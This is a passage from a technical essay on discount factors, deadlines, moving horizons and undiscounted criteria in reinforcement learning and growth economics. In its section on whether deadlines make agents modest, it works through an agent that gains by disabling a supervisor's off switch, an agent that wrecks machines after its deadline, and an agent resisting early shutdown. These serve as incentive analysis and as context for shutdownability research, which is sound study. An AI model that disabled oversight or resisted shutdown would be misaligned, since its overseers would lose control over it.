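An agent also tends to lose reward to exploration early in a run. Once it settles on a safe option with a known reward, it learns nothing new about the uncertain one, so it has no reason to go back. An observer who watches only the start of the run sees most of the loss and little of the gain.

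The optimality result covers a narrow class of problems. It requires arms to stay unchanged while the agent isn't using them, and the tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025) treats "restless" arms, which can change at any time, as a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that nobody had found an equivalent index for problems in which actions have delayed consequences. According to *Infomax strategies*, calculating the index also becomes intractable as γ approaches 1, because the number of sequences to consider grows exponentially. Very patient agents in complicated environments will have to approximate, so some will explore more or less than is optimal for their own objectives.

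### When γ can change the best policy

The machine, the tool and the test each have only one break-even point because their losses come before their gains. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of break-even points between two reward streams can't exceed the number of times the difference between them changes sign. An investment that starts with a loss, then brings gains, and ends with another loss can have two break-even points.

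For example, suppose a machine costs 9 units now, produces 28 at the next step and costs 20 to dismantle at the step after that. Its value is −9 + 28γ − 20γ², which is positive only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.9. An impatient agent should refuse the machine because it discounts the later output too heavily to justify the purchase price, and a very patient agent should refuse it because it gives nearly full weight to the cost of dismantling.

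In some environments γ makes no difference at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, work out which ones. They consider environments with a finite number of states, in which every action has a certain outcome and each state carries a fixed reward. Their Theorem 10 gives the exact condition under which some assignment of rewards makes the best policy depend on γ. From the starting state, the agent must be able to move to either of two states, A and B, and there must be a third state, C, such that:

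- B leads to C in one step, but A does not; and
- either the starting state does not lead to C in one step, or A leads back to neither itself nor B.

Roughly, the agent must be able to delay gratification. The workshop meets the condition because A is ordinary work, B is the first stage of building, and C is the second stage, which the agent can reach only through the first. The alternative in the second condition covers cases where C is available immediately but choosing A would cut off other rewards. Suppose A gives 1 and then nothing, while B gives 0.9 and leads to C, which gives another 0.9. An agent that cares only about the next reward should choose A, and a more patient one should choose B.

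If every state leads directly to every other, the condition fails. The agent can always move to the state with the highest reward without losing access to a better option later. A patient agent and an impatient one would therefore behave identically, and an observer could not infer anything about γ from their behaviour.

Theorem 10 is about what is possible for some reward function, so a particular reward function may still give the same best policy at every γ. For example, if the workshop tool adds nothing to output, no agent should build it, whatever its γ.

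No single γ is high enough to settle the best policy for every reward function. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of R at the next step and a reward of 1 at the step after that. It should wait only if γ exceeds R, and R can be arbitrarily close to 1. For any particular reward function, however, the mathematician David Blackwell showed that the best policy changes only a finite number of times as γ rises toward 1, so it stays the same for every γ between the last change and 1.

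Turner and colleagues' Lemma 11 shows that in an environment with |S| states, any two courses of action can swap places in the agent's ranking at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ rises from 0 to 1. An agent that follows a fixed policy in such an environment must revisit a state within |S| steps and then repeat the same cycle forever, so the value of its path is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such paths have equal value only where a polynomial of degree at most 2|S| − 1 is zero. One of its roots is at γ = 0, because both paths begin in the same state, and that leaves at most 2|S| − 2 others.

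The limit is loose in simple cases. The workshop has 13 states, counting a starting state, ordinary work, ten stages of building and work with the tool, so Lemma 11 allows 24 swaps between working and building. There is only one, at 0.960. The limit also applies to each pair of courses separately, so the best policy could change more often than the limit in an environment with many possible courses. Turner and colleagues offer tighter limits only as conjectures.

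### What an observer can infer

An observer who knows an agent's rewards and beliefs, and knows that it plans perfectly, can infer a range for γ from its choices. An agent that buys the machine but doesn't build the tool has a γ between 0.952 and 0.960. One that does both but doesn't test the technique has a γ between 0.960 and 0.996. One that tests the technique has a γ above 0.996.

An agent's patience can't explain some combinations of choices. If an agent tests the technique but refuses to build the tool, no γ fits both choices, and neither does any other set of weights that never rises with delay. For the test to be worthwhile, the first five steps must hold less than 2% of the total weight. The next five steps can't hold more than the first five, so more than 96% of the weight lies beyond step 10, and the tool would clearly be worth building. The observer must have misjudged something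 else about the agent.

Usually an observer doesn't know the agent's rewards or beliefs for certain. An agent with γ = 0.98 might also test the technique, for several reasons:

- It might believe that the chance of success is above 53%, instead of 10%.
- It might have a different goal. If the test itself gave the agent a reward of more than about 0.81 per step, it would be worthwhile even with the original odds.
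- It might have made a mistake, for example by misjudging the value of later output.

In each case the observer sees the same five idle steps as with a patient agent.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It requires a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, which usually includes an assumed γ. If that γ is wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong too. Suppose an observer assumes γ = 0.9 and sees an agent build the workshop tool. At that γ the tool should not be worth building, so the observer might conclude that the agent gets a reward of about 0.73 for each step it spends building.

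That mistake could matter if the observer used the inferred reward function to design another agent. With γ = 0.98 and the original rewards, an agent should build a ten-step tool only if it raises output by more than 22%. The added reward for building lowers that threshold to just over 6%. The new agent would waste time on tools that fall between the two thresholds because its designer mistook the observed agent's patience for a preference for building.

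Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this problem is general. If the assumed γ is wrong, none of the standard models guarantees a reward function with the right optimal policies, except in trivial environments where actions make no difference. They point out that researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which γ an agent used. Errors in the assumed noise of an agent's choices are less serious under Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which the agent chooses better actions more often but not always. If the amount of noise is the only mistake, the inferred reward function still ranks policies correctly.

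Skalse and Abate also discuss an exception, where only one transition between states carries any reward, and say that γ then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is true when the outcomes of actions are certain, because at any γ the agent should reach the reward as soon as it can. It can fail when outcomes are uncertain. If a risky route has a 50% chance of reaching the reward, and a safe route always reaches it but takes two steps longer, the safe route is better only when γ² exceeds 0.5.

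In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct result, but left this for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. In the worst case, it is no closer than a random guess.

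A small example based on theirs shows why. An agent can go to a final state directly or through a middle state. From any reward function for this environment, we can make a second by adding 980 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.98 the changes cancel out, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.98 can't tell the two functions apart. But if the agent's real γ is 0.99, the changes make the middle route worse by 10. If the original rewards favoured that route by less than 10, the direct route is better under the second function.

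The closer the two discount factors are, the larger these cancelling rewards must be to have the same effect. If the real γ were 0.9801, they would have to be 100 times larger. Few plausible goals involve a huge bonus followed one step later by an almost equal penalty. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, though it is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true one.

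The risk seems more limited with simple rewards. For choices like those in the table, misjudging γ leads to a wrong conclusion only if a break-even point lies between the assumed γ and the real one. An observer who assumes 0.98 would correctly predict all three choices if the agent's γ is 0.99, but would be wrong about the test if it is 0.999.

Inferring γ and the reward function together doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both an agent's goal and how it makes decisions from a single set of observations. Knowing the discount function may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that when an agent's discounting isn't exponential, its behaviour generally doesn't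 contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

An observer can get better evidence by changing the agent's situation. An agent that builds the ten-step tool might have γ = 0.999 and care only about output, or it might have γ = 0.9 and get an extra reward of 0.75 for each step of building. If the observer makes the tool take 50 steps to build, the patient agent should still build it, because the project would be worth about 43% more to it than ordinary work. The agent rewarded for building should refuse, because the project would be worth about 25% less to it than ordinary work. A mistaken agent might do either, but repeating the experiment with different building times would show whether its choices follow a consistent break-even point.

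## Deadlines and moving horizons

A deadline gives equal weight to every step before it and none to any step after it. Suppose the workshop agent adds up its output, without discounting, over H steps. With N steps left, ordinary work produces N units and building the tool produces 1.5(N − 10), so building is better when N is greater than 30.

If H = 100, the agent has 90 steps left at step 10. Building would yield 120 units and ordinary work 90, so it should build. At step 75 it has 25 steps left. Building would yield 22.5 units and ordinary work 25, so it should keep working. A discounting agent with an infinite horizon would make the same choice at both steps.

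A project that takes n steps and then multiplies output by m is worthwhile if more than mn/(m − 1) steps remain. The table compares this threshold with the effective horizon at which a discounting agent breaks even on the same project.

| Spending | Steps that must remain before the deadline | Effective horizon at break-even γ |
|---|---|---|
| Resources: 20 units once for 1 more per step | more than 21 | 21 |
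| Preparation: 10 idle steps for 50% more output | more than 30 | 25 |
| Side activity: 5 idle steps for a 10% chance of 20% more output | more than 255 | 253 |

The effective horizon is a reasonable estimate of the equivalent deadline, but it underestimates the deadline for the tool because rewards beyond the horizon still count.

### Working backwards from the last step

Backward induction is the standard way to find the best policy for a task with a deadline. It starts at the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. It then moves back one step at a time, each time picking the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the best total obtainable afterwards, which it has already computed.

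In the workshop, let V(N) be the best total with N steps left and no tool, so V(0) = 0. V(N) is the larger of 1 + V(N − 1), from another step of ordinary work, and 1.5(N − 10), from starting to build the tool. Ordinary work is better until N = 30, where the two are equal. At N = 31, building yields 31.5 and ordinary work yields 31. At N = 100, building at once yields 135, and each step of delay lowers the total by half a unit.

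Once the agent has started the tool, it has no reason to abandon it. After j of the ten stages, finishing is better than ordinary work if more than 3(10 − j) steps remain. Each stage uses one step but lowers this threshold by three.

An agent with a deadline may still do best by producing no output for a long time. Suppose it starts with one machine, and each machine can make either 1 unit of output or a tenth of a new machine per step. With N steps left, a tenth of a machine can produce (N − 1)/10 units before the deadline, so making machines is better when N is greater than 11. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent should make only machines for 89 steps and only output for the last 11. It finishes with about 53,000 units, compared with 100 if it never made machines.

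The agent stops investing near the end because new machines would not have time to produce as much as it took to build them. Its existing machines are worth nothing to it after the deadline, so if it could scrap them for extra output, it would scrap them all on the last step.

### Agents that cannot see the clock

An agent can follow a policy that depends on the time left only if it can tell how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that many popular benchmarks imposed a time limit without telling the agent how much time remained. Two situations that differ only in the time left look identical to such an agent, so it learns a single average value for both.

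In one example, an agent can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping lands it in a trap, where it gets a reward of -1 at every later step. If the agent knows how much time is left, it should wait and jump on the last step. If it doesn't know and must always take the same action, it can do no better than to stay.

The time left also affects how much risk is worth taking. In another example, an agent in a queue of cars gets a reward only if it reaches an exit before the deadline. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward with 80% probability but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. Backward induction shows that an agent two places from the exit should overtake if it has two or three steps left and stay in the queue if it has four or more. Agents with a clock learned to adapt to the time left in this way, while agents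 without one settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous driving.

Pardo and colleagues also compared a standard learning algorithm with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks. The clock improved performance and stability, most clearly when the algorithm did not discount. In one task, a one-legged robot was rewarded for travelling forward. With a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, which they call a "photo finish". The simulation ended before the robot could fall and affect its score.

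An agent that doesn't know its deadline may be right to start projects that an observer who knows the deadline can see will fail. Suppose the workshop agent is switched on with anywhere from 1 to 100 steps left, each equally likely, and isn't told how many. Building the tool at once beats ordinary work by about 11 units on average, so the agent should build. But in 29 of the 100 cases, fewer than 30 steps remain and building reduces its output.

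Training runs can have a time limit even when the objective has no deadline. Pardo and colleagues trained a robot in runs of 200 steps, but changed the algorithm to include an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned after the cut-off. The robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

### The turnpike

The machine-making agent reserves the last 11 steps for output whether H is 20 or 2,000, so a later deadline only gives it more steps of growth. In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described a more general version of this pattern. In their model, a planner starts with stocks of several goods and wants as much as possible of a chosen mix at the end of a fixed period. The goods help to produce one another, and one mix grows faster than any other. If the period is long enough, the best path moves close to the fastest-growing mix, stays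 there for most of the period, and turns towards the chosen mix only near the end.

*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes the comparison that gave the turnpike result its name. A turnpike is a fast road that runs alongside a network of minor roads. A driver may have no reason to use it on a short trip, but on a long trip it is worth a detour.

The result holds because every step away from the fastest-growing mix reduces the final stock by some proportion, while the loss from joining and leaving that mix is limited however long the horizon is. Suppose the best mix grows by 10% per step and any noticeably different mix grows by at most 8%. Suppose also that a simple plan of joining the best mix, staying on it and converting the stock at the end would achieve at least half of what 10% growth throughout would give. Each step away from the best mix multiplies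 the final stock by at most 1.08/1.10, so 38 such steps would leave less than half, and the simple plan would do better. The best path therefore spends at most 37 steps away from the turnpike, whether the horizon is 100 steps or 10,000. The economist Roy Radner introduced this style of proof in 1961.

McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved turnpike theorems for growth models that change over time, though without uncertainty. In other problems the turnpike is a fixed state. Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for systems where the cost depends on the squared distance from a target. At time t in a run of length T, the distance between the best path and the turnpike is at most a constant times

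e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t))

The first term fades after the start, and the second becomes large only near the deadline. The rate ν does not depend on T. If ν = 0.1 and T = 100, the sum is about 1 at each end and 0.013 in the middle.

A long deadline does not always lead to endless accumulation. *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* (Cass, 1966) considers a planner who values consumption throughout a finite period. The turnpike in that model is a version of the "golden rule", the capital stock that gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain. The planner has no reason to stay above it for long, because extra capital adds too little output to cover its upkeep. By contrast, the machine-making agent keeps accumulating because each new machine is as productive as the last.

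An agent's behaviour in the middle of a long run is weak evidence of its deadline. At step 500, a machine-making agent with a deadline at step 1,000 and one with a deadline at step 10,000 are both making only machines.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

A moving horizon always lies the same number of steps ahead. Suppose an agent counts only the reward from the current step and the next 49. It has 100 units of savings, which grow by 2% per step, and its reward equals the amount it spends. At step 0, the best plan is to save everything until step 49 and then spend about 264 units. At step 1, the objective also counts step 50, and waiting until then would let the agent spend 269. At step 49, it plans to wait until step 98 and spend 696. The agent never spends anything, because at every step it does better by planning to wait until the end of the horizon. An agent with a fixed deadline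 after 50 steps would spend its 264 units at step 49.

This complete postponement depends on reward being proportional to spending. If the reward were the square root of the amount spent, the agent would do better to spread its spending over many steps. At each step it would then spend about 1.2% of its savings, and the savings would still grow by about 0.8%.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter show that a very short moving horizon can have the same effect. Their agent can collect one reward, which is worth 1/2 at first, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 after that, and so on. An agent that only counts rewards within a two-step horizon always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

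Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent's plans are time-consistent in every environment only if, at any later time, its weights on future dates are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. A fixed deadline meets this condition because each step before the deadline keeps a weight of 1 until that step arrives. The 50-step moving horizon fails it because step 50 has a weight of 0 at step 0 and 1 at step 1, and no multiple of 0 equals 1.

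The saver's postponement is wasteful even by its own time weights. Under its weights at step 0, never spending scores 0 and spending everything at once scores 100. Never spending also scores worst under its weights at every later step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this kind of inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. Better predictions would stop the saver from relying on spending that never happens, though its weights at different dates would still conflict.

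Moving horizons are nevertheless common in practice. Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that chess programs often limit their planning depth this way to keep the search manageable. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in games, probably because few games reward endless waiting.

Engineers also use moving horizons in model predictive control, which *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) describes as tremendously successful. The controller plans a limited distance ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. The turnpike result helps explain why this can work. If the best long-run course is to stay near a steady state, the first steps of a long enough plan lead towards it, and the controller replans before it reaches the last steps. The saver fails because all of its reward comes in those last steps,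 which it never reaches.

### Does a deadline make an agent modest?

A deadline removes an agent's reason to pursue gains that would arrive after it, so designers might hope that setting one would stop the agent from gathering more resources or influence than its task needs.

A deadline short enough to keep a slow agent from accumulating resources may leave a faster one plenty of time to do so. If a machine can make a fraction g of a new machine per step, investment is worthwhile when more than 1 + 1/g steps remain. This threshold is 11 steps at 10% growth but 3 at 50%.

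Drastic acts can also be worthwhile before the deadline. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a supervisor will switch off the workshop agent before it produces anything. The agent can remove this risk by spending 10 steps disabling the switch. With 100 steps left, it gets 90 units if it disables the switch and an expected 80 if it doesn't. Disabling the switch is better whenever more than 50 steps remain.

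An agent whose objective ignores late results can still have a reason to work toward them if someone pays for them in advance. At step 75, building the tool reduces the workshop agent's output by 2.5 units. If someone who will use the tool after step 100 pays the agent 3 units for it in advance, the agent should build it.

A deadline also has less effect when the agent is uncertain about it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an agent's lifetime is often unknown in advance because people decide how long to run it based on its results. Suppose the agent at step 75 believes there is a 10% chance that its supervisor will extend the deadline by 100 steps, and its objective would count the extra steps. It then expects 35 more steps on average, which is enough to justify building.

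A more serious problem is that the objective gives no weight to damage after the deadline. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes an agent with a fixed lifetime that "does not care what happens after that". Suppose the workshop agent can get 1% more output on its last step by running the machines until they break permanently. Its best policy is to break them, even if they could otherwise have kept working for years. The robot that fell after its photo finish is a mild example of the same problem.

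A shorter deadline can make an agent more destructive. An agent with 1,000 steps left has good reason to keep its machines working, but it no longer has that reason when one step is left. Shortening the deadline leaves less time for large schemes, but it also means that more of the harm comes after the deadline, when the objective no longer counts it. Which effect is larger depends on how much damage the agent can do in the time it has.

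One remedy is to value what the agent leaves behind at the deadline. If the objective adds v units for leaving a finished tool, the workshop agent should build whenever more than 30 − 2v steps remain, provided it has time to finish. With v = 5, the threshold falls to 20 steps, so building becomes worthwhile at step 75. But this also restores some of the incentive to accumulate that the deadline was meant to remove.

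A deadline also gives an agent no reason to switch itself off afterwards unless the objective rewards doing so. Suppose the agent's total reward before the deadline must lie between 0 and 150, and the objective subtracts 1,500 if the agent is still running afterwards. If the agent has some way to shut down with certainty, it can guarantee a total of at least 0. Its best policy therefore cannot leave more than a 10% chance of still running, because a higher chance would make its expected total negative. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop on schedule, but the agent can still have a reason to resist being stopped early.

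Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose an alternative that does not rely on a deadline. They train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. When such an agent can affect how long it runs, it chooses at random among the available lengths and then does as well as it can within the chosen length. This is meant to keep the agent from resisting shutdown at any point.

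## Infinite horizons without discounting

If the workshop agent has no deadline and does not discount, its objective cannot rank ordinary work against building the tool, because both totals are infinite. Even working on one step in every thousand gives an infinite total, so the agent has no reason to work harder or to build anything.

Economists and mathematicians have proposed several ways to compare policies without discounting or infinite totals. These methods mostly give the same rankings when gains are permanent, but they differ on whether a finite amount of waste matters.

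### Reward per step

An average-reward objective can rank these policies by their long-run reward per step. Ordinary work scores 1, building the tool scores 1.5, and working on one step in a thousand scores 0.001.

Average reward per unit of time can rank policies whose total rewards are all infinite, without a discount factor. Suppose a go player plays forever, and each win is worth 1 and each loss is worth −1. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time, so his expected gain is 0.4 per hour. If he plays quickly, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time, so his expected gain is 0.2 per game, or 0.6 per hour. His expected total is infinite either way, but quick play has the higher average reward per hour. An observer who counted points per game would think the quick play was careless.

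The weakness of average reward is that it ignores temporary gains and losses. Suppose an agent idles for a million steps and then produces 1 unit per step forever. Its average is 0.9 after ten million steps, 0.999 after a billion, and 1 in the limit. An agent that works from the start also averages 1, so average reward does not penalize any finite amount of waste. Finite gains don't affect the limit either, so the agent has no reason to collect a one-time bonus of a million units.

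This matters less in environments where every policy keeps returning to every situation. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) notes that average reward is already the most selective criterion there. A fixed policy that idles in one of those situations will idle every time it returns, which lowers its average. An agent can idle for a million steps and then stop only if it can count steps or starts in situations it never revisits.

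Average reward may also never settle. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it idles. If it works for 1 step, idles for 9, works for 90, idles for 900, and so on, its average reward keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an agent in a never-ending process should maximise average reward, and it handles this problem by using the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, which is about 0.09 in this example.

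### Counting the idle steps

Under the overtaking criterion, one policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, its running total is always at least as high. An agent that works from the start is a million units ahead of the idling agent at every step after the millionth, so its policy is better by this criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits the idea to Koopmans and to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who both published it in 1965.

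For some pairs of policies, the one with the higher total reward keeps changing as the horizon grows. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* gives the example of the streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, … The first has the higher total after any odd number of steps, and the second has the higher total after any even number. This can also happen when rewards do not grow. If stream A is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and stream B is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, A's total is higher by 1 after every odd number of steps and lower by 1 after every even number.

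Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, notes that an overtaking-optimal policy need not exist, and gives axioms for two alternative criteria. One is average overtaking, which Arthur Veinott introduced. It averages the leads over time, so A's leads of +1 and −1 cancel and the two streams tie.

The other, 0-discount optimality, is equivalent to bias optimality in environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy's bias is the sum of the differences between its rewards and its own long-run average:

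bias = [r(0) − ρ] + [r(1) − ρ] + [r(2) − ρ] + …

Here ρ is the policy's average reward, and the rewards are expected values. If the sum keeps oscillating, its long-run average can replace it. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among policies with the highest average reward. The agent that works from the start has a bias of 0, because each of its rewards equals its average reward. The idling agent earns 1 unit less than its average on each of a million steps, so its bias is −1,000,000. According to *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), a bias-optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

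A Blackwell-optimal policy is best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. This criterion rules out idling for a million steps before starting work. If each step of work earns a reward of 1, working from the start scores 1/(1 − γ), and idling first multiplies that score by γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which makes it lower at every γ below 1.

| Criterion | What it compares | Working from the start against idling for a million steps |
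|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Long-run reward per step | A tie, at 1 |
| Overtaking | Running totals at all late enough steps | Ahead by 1,000,000 |
| Bias optimality | Total difference from the average, among policies with the best average | 0 against −1,000,000 |
| Blackwell optimality | Discounted scores at every γ close enough to 1 | Better at every γ below 1 |

A single family of tests connects average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* defines n-discount optimality by taking the difference between two policies' discounted scores, multiplying it by (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ, and checking its sign as γ approaches 1. A higher n magnifies smaller differences:

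- At n = −1, the test is equivalent to average reward. The lead from working at once is close to 1,000,000 when γ is near 1, but multiplying it by 1 − γ shrinks it to zero.
- At n = 0, the test is equivalent to bias optimality, and the lead stays at 1,000,000.
- Passing the test at every n is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

Streams A and B show why the higher tests can matter. A's discounted lead over B is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the streams tie at n = 0. At n = 1 the lead is divided by 1 − γ, so it approaches 1/2 and A wins. A therefore ranks above B under Blackwell optimality because its rewards come slightly earlier, even though neither running total stays ahead. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes Blackwell-optimal policies as also minimising temporary costs "to some degree".

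### What still counts as waste

Under all four criteria in the table, a permanent improvement outweighs any finite loss. Suppose an agent can raise its output by 0.1% forever, but only by first producing nothing for a million steps. It should do so under every criterion, although its total output will take about a billion steps to catch up with what it would have produced otherwise. An exponential discounter would need an effective horizon of about a billion steps to make the same choice.

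The criteria rank the options differently when the improvement is temporary. If the workshop tool breaks after 30 steps of use, building it loses 10 units of reward and gains 15. If it breaks after 15 steps, the gain is only 7.5. Because the agent can build only once, its long-run average reward is 1 whether or not it builds, so the average-reward criterion ranks all the options equally. Under the other three criteria, building the longer-lasting tool is better than not building, and building the other is worse. In effect, these criteria compare undiscounted gains and losses whenever the long-run averages are equal.

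An agent can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by using a high enough γ, but it is hard to determine how high is enough. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that it isn't enough to find the γ above which one Blackwell-optimal policy remains best, because a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal can tie with it at a higher γ. For example, suppose one option gives rewards of 0.64, 0, 1 and another gives 0, 1.6, 0, with equal rewards afterwards. The first option's discounted return minus the second's is 0.64 − 1.6γ + γ² = (γ − 0.8)². The first is therefore better at every γ except 0.8, where the two tie and an algorithm could return either. The paper defines a Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted objective is also Blackwell-optimal.

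### When there is always a better date

Some problems have no best policy, however the agent compares its options. The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces. A bottle of EverBetter wine improves forever. Whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

Lattimore and Hutter's one-time reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer the agent waits, has the same structure. Without discounting, it is always better to collect the reward one step later, but never collecting it is worse than collecting it at any step.

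The undiscounted criteria do not fix this. Every policy has an average reward of 0, even one that never collects, because a single reward's contribution to the average shrinks to 0 over time. Under the overtaking criterion, waiting one more step before collecting always leads to a higher total eventually. Since every average is 0, a policy's bias equals its total reward, and no policy has the highest total.

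With discounting, there is a best time to collect, but it depends heavily on γ. Delaying from step t to step t + 1 is worthwhile as long as (t + 2)² is less than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the best times to collect are steps 8 and 9, which are equally good. With an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, they are steps 98 and 99. As γ approaches 1, the best time grows without limit, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell's guarantee that such a policy exists does not apply here because the reward can take infinitely many values, each corresponding to a different state, so there are infinitely many states.

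Without discounting, no policy is best, because whether the agent picks a date to collect the wine or never collects it, another policy scores higher. The agent can still choose sensibly when the reward has a ceiling. At step 98 the wine is worth 0.99, and waiting longer could add at most 0.01. If its value doubled every year, any date would be much worse than some later date.

A fixed stock can cause the same problem. The *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* entry describes a cake that never spoils or grows, an example it attributes to the economist David Gale. Each generation benefits less from each additional slice, so equal shares are best. If the cake has size 1 and the value of a slice is the square root of its size, dividing the cake equally among 100 generations gives a total value of 10, and dividing it among 10,000 gives 100. But an equal share among infinitely many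 generations is zero, so nobody eats any cake and the total value is 0.

A growing population can also make endless delay attractive. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans tested different discount rates in a simple model of economic growth. If the objective adds up utility per person, an optimal path exists at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. If the objective also weights utility by population size, it is always better to wait a little longer before enjoying the benefits of early sacrifice. When the population grows by 3% a year, the same standard of living counts for 3% more each year, which acts like a negative discount rate. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans (1975) said that the discount rate must then be at least 3% for an optimal path to exist. Setting a deadline a century away instead would cause an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up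 of consumption" just before it.

The go player, whose week-long lessons each turn 1% of his losses into wins, does have a best policy under average reward. He can take lessons in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and play quickly the rest of the time. The share of weeks he spends on lessons falls toward zero while his win rate approaches 100%, so his average approaches the maximum of 3 points per hour. But after a century he would have taken only 13 lessons and would still be losing about 35% of his games.

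Under the overtaking criterion, that schedule is not the best policy, and no other policy is either. If he plays one week and takes a lesson the next, swapping the two weeks raises his total from then on, so a best policy would have to put all the lessons first. But if the lessons end, adding one more before he starts playing eventually gives a higher total, and if they never end, he never plays. There is a best policy under average reward only because the average doesn't depend on how slowly he improves.

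### Ramsey's distance from bliss

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save if it will last forever. He refused to discount later enjoyment, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and a product of "the weakness of the imagination". He found a way to penalise delay while still counting every date equally.

Ramsey gave little argument for rejecting discounting. The *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* entry traces the view to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the time at which someone lives does not change the value of their happiness. Sidgwick made an exception for uncertainty about whether future people will exist. Ramsey's model assumed that no disaster would destroy the nation's savings.

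Ramsey avoided infinite totals by assuming a maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called bliss. An economy might reach this maximum or only approach it. He minimised the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of bliss, instead of maximising total enjoyment.

In the workshop, bliss is 1.5 units per step, the rate of output with the tool. The total shortfalls are:

- Building at once: 10 × 1.5 = 15.
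- Working for 100 steps and then building: 100 × 0.5 + 15 = 65.
- Idling for a million steps and then building: 1,500,015.
- Never building: infinite.

Any policy that builds the tool is infinitely better than one that never does, and among policies that do build it, the shortfall measures how much each one loses. For policies that eventually reach bliss, the shortfall is the bias with its sign reversed. Bias compares each policy with its own average, whereas Ramsey used the best rate that any policy could achieve.

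Ramsey also had to show that a nation could approach bliss without giving up too much of its income forever. He noted in a footnote that saving 1/n in the nth year makes capital grow without limit, while the yearly sacrifice shrinks to zero. The go player's increasingly rare lessons work the same way.

The method works only if the shortfall shrinks quickly enough. If it is 1/k at step k, the total is infinite, but if it is 1/k², the total is less than 2. The method fails for the go player because his total shortfall from 3 points per hour is infinite however many lessons he takes. If he takes finitely many, he keeps losing some games forever, and if he takes infinitely many, he loses infinitely many weeks of play. Koopmans called Ramsey's device a "narrow escape for virtue" and said that more realistic models, such as those with a growing population, can make it fail.

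Another objection to treating all dates equally is that it may require poorer people today to make large sacrifices for later generations. Investment is productive, so a unit saved now can provide more than a unit of consumption later, and later generations may therefore be richer. Some economists see this as a reason to discount, although an objective can also address it by giving less value to extra consumption by rich people.

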